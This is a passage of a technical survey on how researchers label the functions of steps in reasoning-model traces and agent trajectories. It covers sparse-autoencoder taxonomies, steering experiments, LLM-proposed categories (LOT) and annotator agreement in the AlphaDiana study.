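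### Checks during the work and checks of the answer

Small segments allow separate labels for local verification, which checks a step in the middle of a solution, and final-answer verification, which checks the solution after the model reaches an answer. In one chemistry trace, a model calculates the mass of part of a molecule as 31, writes "Wait", and corrects it to 45 before going on. Marjanović and colleagues' scheme would label a correction like this during the first attempt as part of the bloom, because reconstruction starts only after an interim answer.

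Lee and colleagues found 19.1 local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because their search pattern for local checks also accepts links that start from a Conclusion, so it may have counted some checks of the final answer as local. Even if it counted all 6.1, about 13 local checks would remain, more than twice the number of final-answer checks. A check can also have one link for the plan to verify and another for the result, and they don't say whether they counted such a check once or twice.

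The local checks seem useful. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 84% of the replacements were valid, compared with 64% of the original steps. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% compared with 5%). By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which most checks of a complete solution repeated the original answer, whether or not it was correct.

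The 64% is surprisingly high because it means that models often "corrected" steps that were already right. Some of those steps may have contained errors that Gemini 3 Flash, which judged validity, missed. Human reviewers judged 61% of the errors it reported to be clearly errors and another 19% to be partly so, but they did not look for errors it had missed.

A reasoning model's comments on its earlier steps also helped predict whether those steps were correct. Steps with positive comments were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps with uncertain comments and 45.6% for steps with negative ones. Marjanović and colleagues had been more skeptical of such comments, because DeepSeek-R1 often expressed confidence in a result and then examined it again. The two findings are compatible, since a model's doubts can indicate which steps are wrong even if its confidence doesn't predict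 when it will stop checking.

The strength of the relationship depends on the annotator, though. On DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, steps with negative comments were correct 49.1% of the time according to Gemini's labels and 63.2% according to GPT-5.1's. Steps with positive comments were correct about 78% of the time according to both sets of labels.

### Subjects, models and the size of the segment

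The traces Lee and colleagues labeled differed more by subject than by model. Mathematics traces had more chains of deduction, science traces more often reached the same conclusion twice, and traces arguing debate motions moved from one plan to the next as the model listed its points.

The form of the questions probably explains part of this. The debating task asked for a position with reasons, which encourages a list-like answer, while the science questions were multiple-choice. The result therefore doesn't establish that a subject has its own structure regardless of how the question is worded, but it means that two models should answer the same questions before anyone compares their labels.

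The three reasoning models' traces had similar structures, including those of gpt-oss-120b, which Marjanović and colleagues found very different from DeepSeek-R1's. The findings may seem to conflict because the studies labeled segments of different sizes. A short trace and a long one can have similar proportions of plans, inferences and checks, even if only the long one starts over after reaching an answer. The studies also used different problems, and Marjanović and colleagues' comparison relied partly on reading examples.

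### Links in the text and causal links

Lee and colleagues compared their text links with a causal measure from *Thought Anchors* that works by hiding an earlier step from the model. The two matched poorly for both QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on both mathematics and science questions.

Annotation errors explain only some of the mismatch. The researchers examined 30 pairs of steps that had very high causal scores but no annotated link in the text. The annotator had missed a link in 23% of them. In the rest, the steps were unrelated in the text or connected only through other steps.

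One of the scheme's rules probably contributes to the mismatch. If a model states a premise early and repeats it later, annotators must link any inference from it to the original statement. The model may draw on the more recent copy, in which case hiding the original would change little. The causal measure is also flawed, because the distance between steps strongly affects its scores. The comparison therefore can't show whether the reader's links or the causal scores better describe what the model used. It does show that a "verify" link is not evidence that the later step depended causally on the earlier one.

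## Categories found in a model's internal activations

In the schemes described so far, people first chose which functions to look for, either from Pólya or from reading traces. Two studies from late 2025 instead used a model's activations to find patterns across segments, then worked out what the patterns meant.

The same five researchers who had named six behaviors by reading traces also wrote *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025). They grouped sentences from reasoning models and found that 10 to 20 categories describe the sentences reasonably well. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers nine models. Categories for calculation and recall appear in all nine, but those for doubt and checking appear in only five. Several categories reflect the subject of the question more than the function of the sentence.

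### Sorting sentences with a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into another form and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, this other form is a list of scores on a set of features, and only a few of the scores can differ from zero at once. For an activation vector x, Venhoff and colleagues' version calculates

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_enc))  
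x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line scores x on every feature, keeps the three largest scores and sets the others to zero. The second line reconstructs x by adding up the directions of those three features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the weights (W and b) to minimize the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂, without any labels for what the features should mean.

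Here x is the average of the activations of all tokens in one sentence, at one layer of the model. The researchers collected traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and split the traces at periods, question marks and exclamation marks into 430,122 sentences.

Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than the activation vector has numbers, which lets them pick out narrow concepts. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50 features, although the vector has 1,536 numbers even in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With so few features, the autoencoder sorts sentences into broad groups, putting each sentence in the group for its highest-scoring feature. If "Let me check that again" scores 4.1 on feature 6, 1.3 on feature 2 and 0.4 on feature 9, it goes into group 6.

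For each group, OpenAI's o4-mini received the 100 sentences with the highest scores and 100 random sentences from the group, then wrote a title and a description of what the category includes and excludes. One category for the model QwQ-32B, "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins", includes "Let me think" and "Wait, let me confirm", but not statements about the problem itself.

### Choosing the number of categories

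To compare autoencoders of different sizes, the team had GPT-4.1-mini produce three scores for each set of categories:

- Consistency: GPT-4.1-mini receives a category's title and description with sentences from inside and outside the group, and decides which ones belong. The score is the F1, averaged over the categories.
- Completeness: it rates from 0 to 10 how well individual sentences fit the category they are in. The score is the average rating divided by 10.
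- Independence: it rates how similar the categories in each pair are. The score is the share of pairs with a similarity below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so the score is 0.8 if 36 of them count as distinct.

Completeness is low when many sentences are in a category only because no better one exists. But vague category descriptions that fit almost any sentence would raise the score, so it means little without the other two.

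The researchers also tried to measure independence from the autoencoder itself, using the cosine similarity between feature directions. The values were consistently near 1.0, so the directions were almost parallel. This may be because all sentence activations share a large component, which every feature has to reproduce. The independence score they used instead shows only that the descriptions differ, not that the model represents the functions separately.

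For each model, the team tried all 60 combinations of six layers and ten category-set sizes, and averaged the three scores for each combination. Larger sets generally scored higher, but most of the improvement came before the number of categories reached 10 to 20. The researchers looked for the point where the gains leveled off because extra categories also add work to the later experiments.

Where the elbow falls depends partly on judgment. In the October 2025 version of the paper by Venhoff and colleagues, the best range is 15 to 25 categories in one passage and 10 to 20 in a figure caption. The final taxonomy for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has only five. This is good evidence that a short list can describe most sentences, but it doesn't show how many functions a model has.

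### Stability and human checks

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a second run could produce different features. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning without first copying another model's traces. With 15 features, 93.3% matched across random seeds, so the categories are not an accident of one training run. A test across seeds can't show whether a different set of questions would produce the same categories.

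According to the October version, nobody had yet compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores with human judgment. The ICML version added human checks, and in one of them, 14 of 15 categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B matched a label written by a person. This supports the category titles, but agreement on individual sentences would be stronger evidence, because a title can fit a category's typical sentences and still fit many others poorly.

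Both checks used 15 categories, but the taxonomy printed for this model has 10 and comes from a different layer than the one used in the stability test. The checks therefore support the method more than they support the printed list.

### Nine taxonomies compared

The nine models are four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, which the ICML version describes as trained with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Together they have 105 categories. The table groups these categories by their descriptions and shows, for each group, how many models have at least one. Some placements are debatable.

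| Kind of category | Open-Reasoner-Zero (4 models) | Distilled (4 models) | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating or rearranging equations | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Recalling facts or formulas | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Restating the task or announcing a step | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Stating a conclusion or answer | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Suggesting possible answers or explanations | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Expressing doubt or checking a step | 0 | 4 | Yes |
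| Legal reasoning | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The first three rows resemble labels people had already written, such as Bogdan and colleagues' active computation, fact retrieval, problem setup and plan generation. The resemblance supports those labels, because the autoencoder formed the groups without them.

The distilled models have several categories for doubt and checking. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, has separate categories for questioning a step ("Wait, hold on, is that correct?") and confirming it ("That seems right."). The closest category in an Open-Reasoner-Zero model is "Evaluating Options", which covers sentences that judge whether a candidate answer is plausible.

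A behavior can occur even when a taxonomy has no category for it. In one of the paper's examples, a base model steered with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's categories gets 1 as the answer to an algebra problem, writes "Let's manually verify the constraints", a check that none of those categories covers, and eventually reaches the correct answer, 17.

None of the nine taxonomies has a category for abandoning an approach, even though backtracking is among the most studied behaviors in reasoning traces. This may be because backtracking is rare. GPT-4o labeled fewer than 2% of sentences in Ward and colleagues' traces as backtracking, and an autoencoder with 5 to 15 features gains little by using one for so few sentences. A method that finds the main differences between sentences can easily miss rare but important functions.

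Some categories seem to reflect a sentence's topic as well as its function. Seven of the nine models have a legal category, such as "Stating Legal Rules" or "Applying Legal Rules to Facts". Under Bogdan and colleagues' labels, stating a legal rule would be fact retrieval. Many of the MMLU-Pro questions are about law, and sentences about law probably have similar activations whatever their function. These categories would presumably disappear if all the questions were about mathematics.

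Other divisions seem to follow the form of the text. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has "Recalling Formulas", which contains mainly bare equations, and "Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas", which contains sentences that state a law or definition in words. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B has "Performing Calculation Steps" for lines such as "Now, perform the multiplication:" and "Calculation Steps" for the arithmetic itself.

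Each model gets its own list of categories, so researchers can't directly compare how often two models plan or check. They first have to decide which categories correspond, which requires the kind of judgment the method was meant to avoid.

### The hybrid-model test

Venhoff and colleagues developed the categories to study what a base model, which has only learned to predict text, gains from reasoning training. It might learn new ways to reason, or it might learn when to use abilities it already has. They tested this by combining each reasoning model with its base model:

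1. The base model processes traces written by the reasoning model. The researchers find the tokens where its top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
2. The autoencoder assigns each of these tokens to a category, using the reasoning model's activations.
3. Training finds one vector per category that makes the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations. A small network sets the strength.
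4. On new problems, the base model writes the solution. The reasoning model processes the same text, the autoencoder picks a category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

In the October version, for example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 63.4% of MATH500 problems, QwQ-32B solved 86.4%, and their hybrid solved 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21.0 of the 23.0 percentage points separating the two models, or 91%.

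The ICML version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports that hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled models. The vectors for the reinforcement-learning models also reproduced the reasoning model's text much better during training. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing abilities, while distillation adds new ones.

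This is narrower than the October conclusion, which did not make this distinction and was based on four distilled models and QwQ-32B. An earlier ICML abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reported five models trained by reinforcement learning, before the researchers reclassified QwQ-32B as mixed.

The 11% figure, far below the 76%, depends heavily on the method. In the October version, the hybrids for the distilled 14B and 32B models recovered 60.4% and 57.1% of the gap on MATH500. That version also steered with a general vector, trained on random samples of reasoning text from all categories. For QwQ-32B, the general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, almost two thirds of the hybrid's total gain. The ICML version describes training only the category vectors and the network that sets their strength. Some of the drop for distilled models may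 therefore come from removing a vector that captured their general style.

The categories may also have worked poorly for some distilled models. The autoencoder learned from averages over whole sentences, but in the hybrid it classifies single tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it assigned 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 to "Problem Restatement" and less than 1% to "Numeric Computation". A solver should not spend most of a solution restating the problem, so that category's title probably doesn't describe what its vector did.

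Part of the gap could have come from the prompts. The base and hybrid models received only the question, so that the prompt would not encourage reasoning. The reasoning models also received instructions to work step by step and put the final answer in a box. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, "Answer Declarations" accounted for 28% of the steered tokens on MATH500. A vector that makes the base model state its answer clearly could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

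In *Reproducibility Report*, a student reproduction of the October test, Nasvytis (2025) tested the smallest pair of models on 500 grade-school problems. Accepting more answer formats raised the three models' scores by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the hybrid still solved only 59.4%, compared with the published 80.8%. The two results are not fully comparable because Nasvytis used a rule to extract the answers, while the original code uses GPT-4.1 as a judge by default. The reproduction did not test the categories themselves.

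A low recovery also doesn't prove that the base model lacks an ability, because the model may have it in a form that one vector per category can't activate. Ward and colleagues found directions in a base model's activations that could steer backtracking in a distilled model, so at least some of what distilled models do probably builds on their base models.

The best evidence that the categories themselves matter comes from a control in the October version. Accuracy was 77.8% when the researchers chose categories at random during the solution, compared with 84.4% when the autoencoder chose them. The 6.6-point difference suggests that the categories contain information about what the model should do next, but it doesn't show that they are better than other sets of categories. Venhoff and colleagues expected that other clustering methods, or labels written by hand, would probably work about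 as well.

### A larger autoencoder for reflection and backtracking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin, used a sparse autoencoder differently in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They gave it 2,048 features and trained it on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. They divided the text at a delimiter token into what they call sentence-level steps, though some contain several sentences. They represented each step by the activation at the delimiter rather than an average over its words.

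There were so many features that the team did not try to name each one. GPT-5 labeled every step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking or other, and the team looked for the features that were most active on steps with each label. The features came from the activations, but people had chosen the two main categories in advance.

The features for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact clusters that partly overlapped, while those for other steps were scattered. The clusters were generally clearer in later layers. There were also separate clusters for responses under 1,000 tokens and responses over 8,000, so features can reflect the length of a response as well as the function of a step.

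To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a list of keywords. Each pair agreed on more than 85% of steps, but the comparison included no human annotator. If 80% of steps were "other" and 15% were reflection, 85% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55. The prompt showed the annotator one step at a time, without the earlier text that a reflection is supposed to re-examine.

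The interventions are more informative. The team averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction w and changed the activation h at the end of each step:

h′ = h + α · w(wᵀh)

The product wᵀh measures the component of h along w. Setting α to −1 removes that component, and setting it to 1 doubles it. On AIME 2025 problems, the average number of reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 58.6 with α at −1.5 and rose to 166.9 with α at 1.5.

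The same directions worked on questions from other subjects without retraining. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, steering one way lowered the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 45.4, and steering the other way raised it to 62.8. On KnowLogic, a set of commonsense reasoning problems, steering lowered the number from 35.6 to 26.0 or raised it to 51.0. This is transfer between subjects in the third sense, but only within one model. The team repeated the analysis on Qwen3-8B but did not report using the smaller model's directions there.

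As with earlier steering experiments, more reflective text does not necessarily mean more careful checking. In one example, the model converted a point to polar coordinates using two, four or six reflection steps and gave the same correct answer each time.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for confidence, a behavior that is harder to define by its wording. They searched for features that made the model's predictions more certain when added to the activations. Steering with these features reduced the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. "Wait" and "Alternatively" became less common at the start of steps, and numbers became more common. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

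The experiment shows that features can help researchers find a direction for a property they have already chosen. This is a weaker result than discovering an unexpected category, though the paper presents it as the discovery of a new behavior. The researchers chose confidence as the goal before searching, and they measured the effect mostly by counting the two behaviors they already had.

### Where human assumptions return

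The October abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* described the method as unbiased and free of assumptions from people or language models. The ICML abstract rightly omits this claim, because the method relies on the researchers' assumptions. They chose sentences as the unit of analysis, set the range for the number of categories, and limited each sentence to three features because they expected a reasoning step to involve few operations.

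Naming the categories adds further assumptions. The prompt describes the sentences in a group as having a similar role and requests their "precise cognitive function", so o4-mini is likely to name a function even when the sentences mainly share a subject or format. The prompt can also include five example categories. Across all nine taxonomies, the descriptions repeatedly exclude the same five things: planning, assumptions, hypotheses, uncertainty and recalled definitions, even though the taxonomies for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models have no category for uncertainty. This suggests that the examples, or some other shared idea of what reasoning consists of, influenced the descriptions.

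The objection is weaker against the groups themselves. The autoencoder formed them before o4-mini named them, so o4-mini could not affect which sentences were grouped together. A person writing a scheme for general reasoning would probably not have included a category for legal rules, so its presence shows that the method can produce results its users did not plan. The number of categories affects how finely the autoencoder divides the text, but calculation, recall and restating the task appear even in the five-category taxonomy.

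Two tests would help evaluate the groups separately from their names. First, o4-mini could describe random collections of sentences, which would show how high the three scores go when there is no real category to find. Second, people could sort new sentences using only the descriptions, and their agreement with the autoencoder would show whether the names match the groups.

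## Categories proposed by a language model that compares traces

Grouping sentences by a model's activations requires access to the model's internals. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected categories in the text alone. They had a language model read traces from two reasoning models, describe how the traces differ, and use those descriptions to label more traces. They call the method LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy, or LOT.

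A simple classifier using these labels could identify which of two models wrote a trace, with 80 to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, base model or training subject. Some of the categories, such as writing a Python function to solve a mathematics problem, appear in no fixed scheme. But LOT identifies only differences between models, so its categories can leave much of a trace unlabeled, and every new pair of models gets a new list.

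### How LOT builds its list

The annotator is Llama-3.3-70B, which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also used for Bloom's levels. The two reasoning models have codenames such as "Omelet", because a real name could reveal a model's size or specialty. LOT then works as follows:

1. Llama reads two traces that answer the same question, one from each model, and knows which model wrote which. It names the features that distinguish them and defines each one.
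2. Llama labels a batch of 40 further pairs with these features.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the source model from the labels.
4. Llama labels a new pair, and the regression predicts who wrote each trace. If a prediction is wrong, Llama learns the correct answer and proposes features that are missing from the list. The process then returns to step 2 with the longer list.
5. Training stops after 20 consecutive iterations without a change to the list, or once it has used twice as many samples as the training set contains.

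Chen and colleagues tried two ways of turning labels into numbers. The first records only whether each feature is present, so a trace with the first and third of three features becomes (1, 0, 1). The second uses Llama to label every sentence with one feature or "Not in Taxonomy", then records how often each feature occurs. On their project page, *Their thoughts tell who they are*, they say they chose logistic regression because its weights are easy to interpret.

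In the presence version, Llama labels both traces side by side, so whether it labels one as containing assumption checks may depend on how many the other contains. The frequency version avoids this by giving Llama one trace at a time. However, Llama summarizes each sentence instead of copying it, so nothing guarantees that it labels every sentence of a long trace.

### Telling twelve models apart

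The team collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (science), MATH-500 and AIME (mathematics), and CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench (predicting the output of code). Each classifier compared two models on one dataset, so guessing would be right half the time.

The classifier told the smallest and largest Qwen3 models (0.6 and 32 billion parameters) apart with 80 to 93% accuracy, and its accuracy declined as the models became closer in size. Models with the same base were generally harder to tell apart, but the classifier distinguished NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-14B from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model it was directly trained from, with 90% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and 95% on LiveCodeBench.

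For comparison, the researchers had Llama label the same traces with Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors, using the same annotation prompts. In the tests of Qwen3 models of different sizes, LOT was 11.7% more accurate on average. The paper also gives detailed results for AceReason against five other models on all five datasets. The averages over those 25 comparisons are:

| Categories | Presence only | Frequency |
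|---|---|---|
| Four fixed behaviors | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| LOT | 71.6% | 85.4% |

LOT's categories were better in both columns, but recording frequency helped more than changing the categories. The four behaviors with frequencies beat LOT without them. Some of the gain may come from the different prompts, and some from length, because a model that writes more will probably have higher counts of most features. The paper has no baseline that uses length alone.

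LOT also has the advantage of using more categories than the four behaviors. In the one test where the paper gives a figure, LOT produced an average of 18 features per run, all proposed for the two models being compared. A fairer test would use a fixed scheme with about as many labels as LOT. The results for AIME are especially uncertain because the test set has only 15 questions. In three of the five AIME comparisons, LOT scored 80% and the four behaviors 67%, a difference of about four traces out of 30.

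Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, also found that the four behaviors barely distinguish models. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed no significant differences in how often each behavior was present. LOT's results suggest this was partly because the labels recorded only whether a behavior was present. Most long traces contain some verification, so a yes-or-no label doesn't show when one model verifies twice as often as another.

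### Categories a fixed scheme would miss

| Category | Where it appeared | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems with code | Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, on mathematics | Pseudocode, a Python function and a written simulation of running it |
| Visualizing molecules | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on science | A compound's name rewritten as a structural formula |
| Checking the output format | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, on code | Repeated rereading of the instructions for presenting the answer |
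| Circular reasoning | Smaller Qwen3 models, on science | Repeated evaluation of the same information |

None of the four behaviors covers solving problems with code. Under Bogdan and colleagues' eight functions, the simulated run would probably count as active computation, which is accurate but doesn't capture what is unusual about it. Seed-Coder, whose reasoning training used only coding data, wrote Python for 20% of the mathematics problems. Llama also found code-based reasoning in 2% of Qwen3-8B's traces, but there Qwen only interpreted code in the question that described a diagram.

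This category is informative but rare. If both models contribute the same number of traces, a trace with this label has a 91% chance (20 out of 22) of coming from Seed-Coder. But a classifier that used only this label would be right 59% of the time, because it would miss the 80% of Seed-Coder's traces that have no such code. LOT needs several categories to reach high accuracy, and the most striking one may add little to that accuracy.

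Checking the output format would count as verification under the four behaviors, which would make Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus seem careful about its results. In the paper's example, the model has already found the answer, 9, but keeps returning to the rule that the answer must appear between two markers with no extra words. Chen and colleagues suggest that training caused this habit, because an automatic grader rewards only answers it can extract. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

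The category name "visualizing" suggests a mental image, but the text only contains a formula, which a scheme like Jeong and colleagues' might label direct mapping. LOT also proposed "inconsistent application of chemical principles", which is a judgment about correctness rather than a function. To apply it, Llama has to spot chemistry mistakes in answers to graduate-level questions.

### Checks of the labels

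Chen and colleagues report no comparison between Llama's labels and human ones. Their only manual check tested whether the categories were stable. They ran LOT five times on the same two models and one code dataset, which produced 93 features. An algorithm grouped these into 17 clusters, and the researchers read the features and named each cluster's theme. Eleven clusters contained features from at least four of the five runs, and only one came from a single run. The categories were therefore fairly stable for this pair of models, but the pair was easy to tell apart, with an average accuracy of 97.2%. Categories might be less consistent for models that are harder to distinguish.

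The prompts may also partly explain the stability, since they give the four behaviors as examples and tell Llama to analyze steps such as planning, reconstruction and solution verification. They also tell Llama not to limit itself to these, and the Python category shows that it didn't, but it still had these examples to start from.

Other studies give mixed evidence about Llama as an annotator. It agreed closely with people on Bloom's levels. But in *TRACES*, where it applied 13 step types to 1,000 steps of mathematics traces, its kappa was only 0.457 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.445 with GPT-4o. Its repeated runs agreed much better with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.722), so most of the disagreement between models was probably not random. Llama's reliability on one set of categories is weak evidence of its reliability on another, and LOT creates a new set each time.

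A 2026 version of the LOT paper, *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*, describes accuracy on unseen traces as validating the quality of the categories. Accuracy does validate their usefulness for prediction, but categories with the wrong names can also predict well. If Llama labeled every "Hmm" as circular reasoning, and only one model wrote "Hmm", the classifier would work perfectly despite the wrong description.

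*The CoT Encyclopedia* included a human evaluation of categories proposed by a language model. Four people reviewed 25 responses each and judged the analyses reasonable in 92 to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for analyses based on the four behaviors. But each response had only one reviewer, so the study can't measure agreement between reviewers. The reviewers saw finished analyses, and people may accept a plausible analysis that they would not have produced themselves.

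### Changing a smaller model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the differences between Qwen3 models affect their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. For each feature, they compared the odds of a correct answer in traces with and without it:

odds ratio = [P(correct | feature) / P(wrong | feature)] / [P(correct | no feature) / P(wrong | no feature)]

For Qwen3-1.7B, checking a solution against the multiple-choice options had an odds ratio of 2.78. The largest model did this about three times as often. Most features that were more common in the largest model had odds ratios above 1 in the smaller ones. Visualizing molecules was an exception, with an odds ratio of 0.43 even in the largest model's traces.

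The small models rarely followed instructions about their traces. Most didn't begin with "I am a large language model" when told to, for example. So instead of instructing the models to reason differently, the team had each one summarize its trace paragraph by paragraph and edit the summary, adding steps associated with correct answers and removing those associated with wrong ones. The model then expanded the edited summary into a new trace and answered from it.

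Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 5.7% for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models did significantly worse when they expanded an unedited summary, so summarizing alone doesn't explain the gain. But summarizing hurt Qwen3-1.7B so much that its edited traces did worse than the originals, though still better than the unedited expansions.

The paper describes this as aligning the smaller models' style with the largest model's, and as evidence that reasoning differences cause performance gaps. The experiment shows that the edits helped, but telling a model to avoid applying scientific principles inconsistently is partly telling it to fix mistakes, and editing gives it a second chance at the problem. A control in which the model tried to improve its summary without being given LOT's features would show whether the features mattered.

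### What a search for differences leaves out

LOT adds a category only when the classifier makes a mistake. If two models plan equally often, LOT never has to add a category for planning, even if planning makes up a third of each model's traces. LOT can also miss real differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if two models differ consistently in several ways, finding any subset of those differences is enough to end training. The frequency version labels the rest of the text "Not in Taxonomy", but the paper doesn't report how much text that is.

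LOT also produces a separate list of categories for each pair of models and each dataset. Comparing all 12 models on all five datasets would take 330 lists, and a feature in one list might be missing from another or defined differently. LOT therefore can't show which of the 12 models plans most. Researchers could use it to propose categories, then choose one list and apply it to every model, but they would still have to check whether people can apply the definitions. *The CoT Encyclopedia* has a similar limitation because its categories changed with the questions. Safety questions, for example, produced a category for preventive versus risk-taking responses.

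*TRACES* instead aimed to cover the whole trace. GPT-4o-mini labeled 6,897 steps from two models in its own words, producing 162 labels for one model and 179 for the other. The researchers then merged these by hand into 13 types. This reintroduced human judgment, which was not always consistent: in their published examples, "Confirmation" became Verification for one model and Self-Talk for the other. They also labeled traces from two new models and trained separate classifiers on each, and these classifiers mostly worked well. This shows that the types can be learned from those models' text, but not that people would agree on them.

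Categories can help identify a model even if they weren't chosen to differ between models. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) grouped common three-word sentence openings from 12 models into seven categories, such as backtracking and inferring, all of which appeared in every model's traces. A classifier given the categories' frequencies and order, along with 8,000 features based on wording, identified the correct model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the categories from that of the wording. For the two Claude 4.5 models, the available traces are summaries, so the classifier may have recognized the summarizer's style.

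A different stopping rule can reduce the risk of ending too early. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, keep adding categories until two consecutive rounds produce few new ones, whether or not the categories predict anything. They criticize earlier automated methods for stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Their categories covered 74 to 91% of those in expert-compiled lists of failures, as judged by GPT-5. Chen and colleagues have no such independent list for checking what LOT missed.

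In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested methods for describing how two models' ordinary responses differ, including one in which a language model proposes the differences. One of their test models had been trained to assume that its user was female. The methods correctly reported that its responses were shorter and less detailed, but they missed the assumption, which almost never showed in the responses because few of the prompts elicited it. LOT can likewise find only differences that the chosen questions bring out in the text.

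## Labels for agents that use tools

The schemes described so far label text that a model writes in one go before it answers. An agent works over many turns, in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and continues. Researchers call the record of a whole run a trajectory.

Functional labels can also describe the steps of an agent's trajectory, but annotators have trouble agreeing on them. In one study, the average kappa among three people was only 0.470. In a much larger study, a person and a model barely agreed on which steps contained reasoning or planning.

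### What tool calls change

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of a coding agent into a reasoning step, an action and an observation. The action is a new kind of segment because it does something outside the text. The observation is the tool's output, which the model did not write, so labels such as "planning" or "verification" can't apply to it.

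The number of segments also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Fan and colleagues tested one version with eight separate tools for tasks such as reading, editing and searching files, and another in which the model mainly used a command line. On the command line, a capable model can search a file, edit it and run a test in a single call. An annotator would then have one segment with several functions, while the version with separate tools might have produced three segments.

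Some checks don't appear as steps because the model didn't write them. When the model edited a Python file with the separate tools, the harness automatically looked for errors and added what it found to the tool's output.

When a run's history became too long, some versions of the harness replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders or summarized earlier turns. An annotator who reads the complete record may therefore see a result that was no longer available to the model when it wrote a later step.

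### AlphaDiana's six labels

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three harnesses with a baseline called Direct, in which the model responds once without tools. The paper labels 2,751 trajectories from Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6 on three sets of difficult questions. Of the trajectories, 1,520 ended in a correct answer and 1,231 in a wrong one.

A segment is either one tool call or one piece of the model's text, usually a paragraph or an item in a list. The model annotator, GPT-5.6-sol, saw the tools' outputs as context but did not label them. It gave each segment one of six labels:

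| Label | What the segment does |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Identifies or restates the task's goals, facts, constraints or answer format |
| Planning | Says what to do next, or how to approach the task, but doesn't do it yet |
| Reasoning | Works toward a solution, for example by calculating, drawing an inference or using a known fact |
| Tool Use | Calls a tool, or directly uses what a tool returned, even if that was an error |
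| Verification | Checks or revises an existing result or interpretation |
| Finalization | Commits to an answer to the whole task, or to being unable to answer |

The labels don't depend on whether a step is correct. A failed check is still Verification, and a call that the harness blocks is still Tool Use.

When a segment has several functions, Zhou and colleagues label it with whichever comes first in this order: Finalization, Tool Use, Verification, Reasoning, Planning, Understanding. In a made-up example, "The script printed 17, which matches my result, so the answer is 17" uses a tool's output, checks a result and gives an answer, so its label is Finalization. Without the last clause, the label would be Tool Use.

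A rule like this makes labeling more consistent but affects the results. Because Tool Use outranks Verification, an agent that tests its answer by running a script gets no Verification label for the call, while a model without tools gets one for doing the same test by hand. A lower share of Verification in an agent's trajectory therefore doesn't show that it checks less. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' rule for Bloom's levels had the opposite effect, since a calculation that served as a check counted as Evaluate. Recording a step's purpose separately from its form, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did with their paragraph labels, would avoid having to choose between the two.

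### Three people and a model

To test the machine's labels, Zhou and colleagues gave three people the same 120 segments with their surrounding context and hid the labels on 60 of the segments. Two people labeled all of those 60, and the third labeled 56.

| Comparison, machine labels hidden | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people (average) | 63.2% | 0.470 |
| Between the model and one person (average) | 76.0% | 0.644 |
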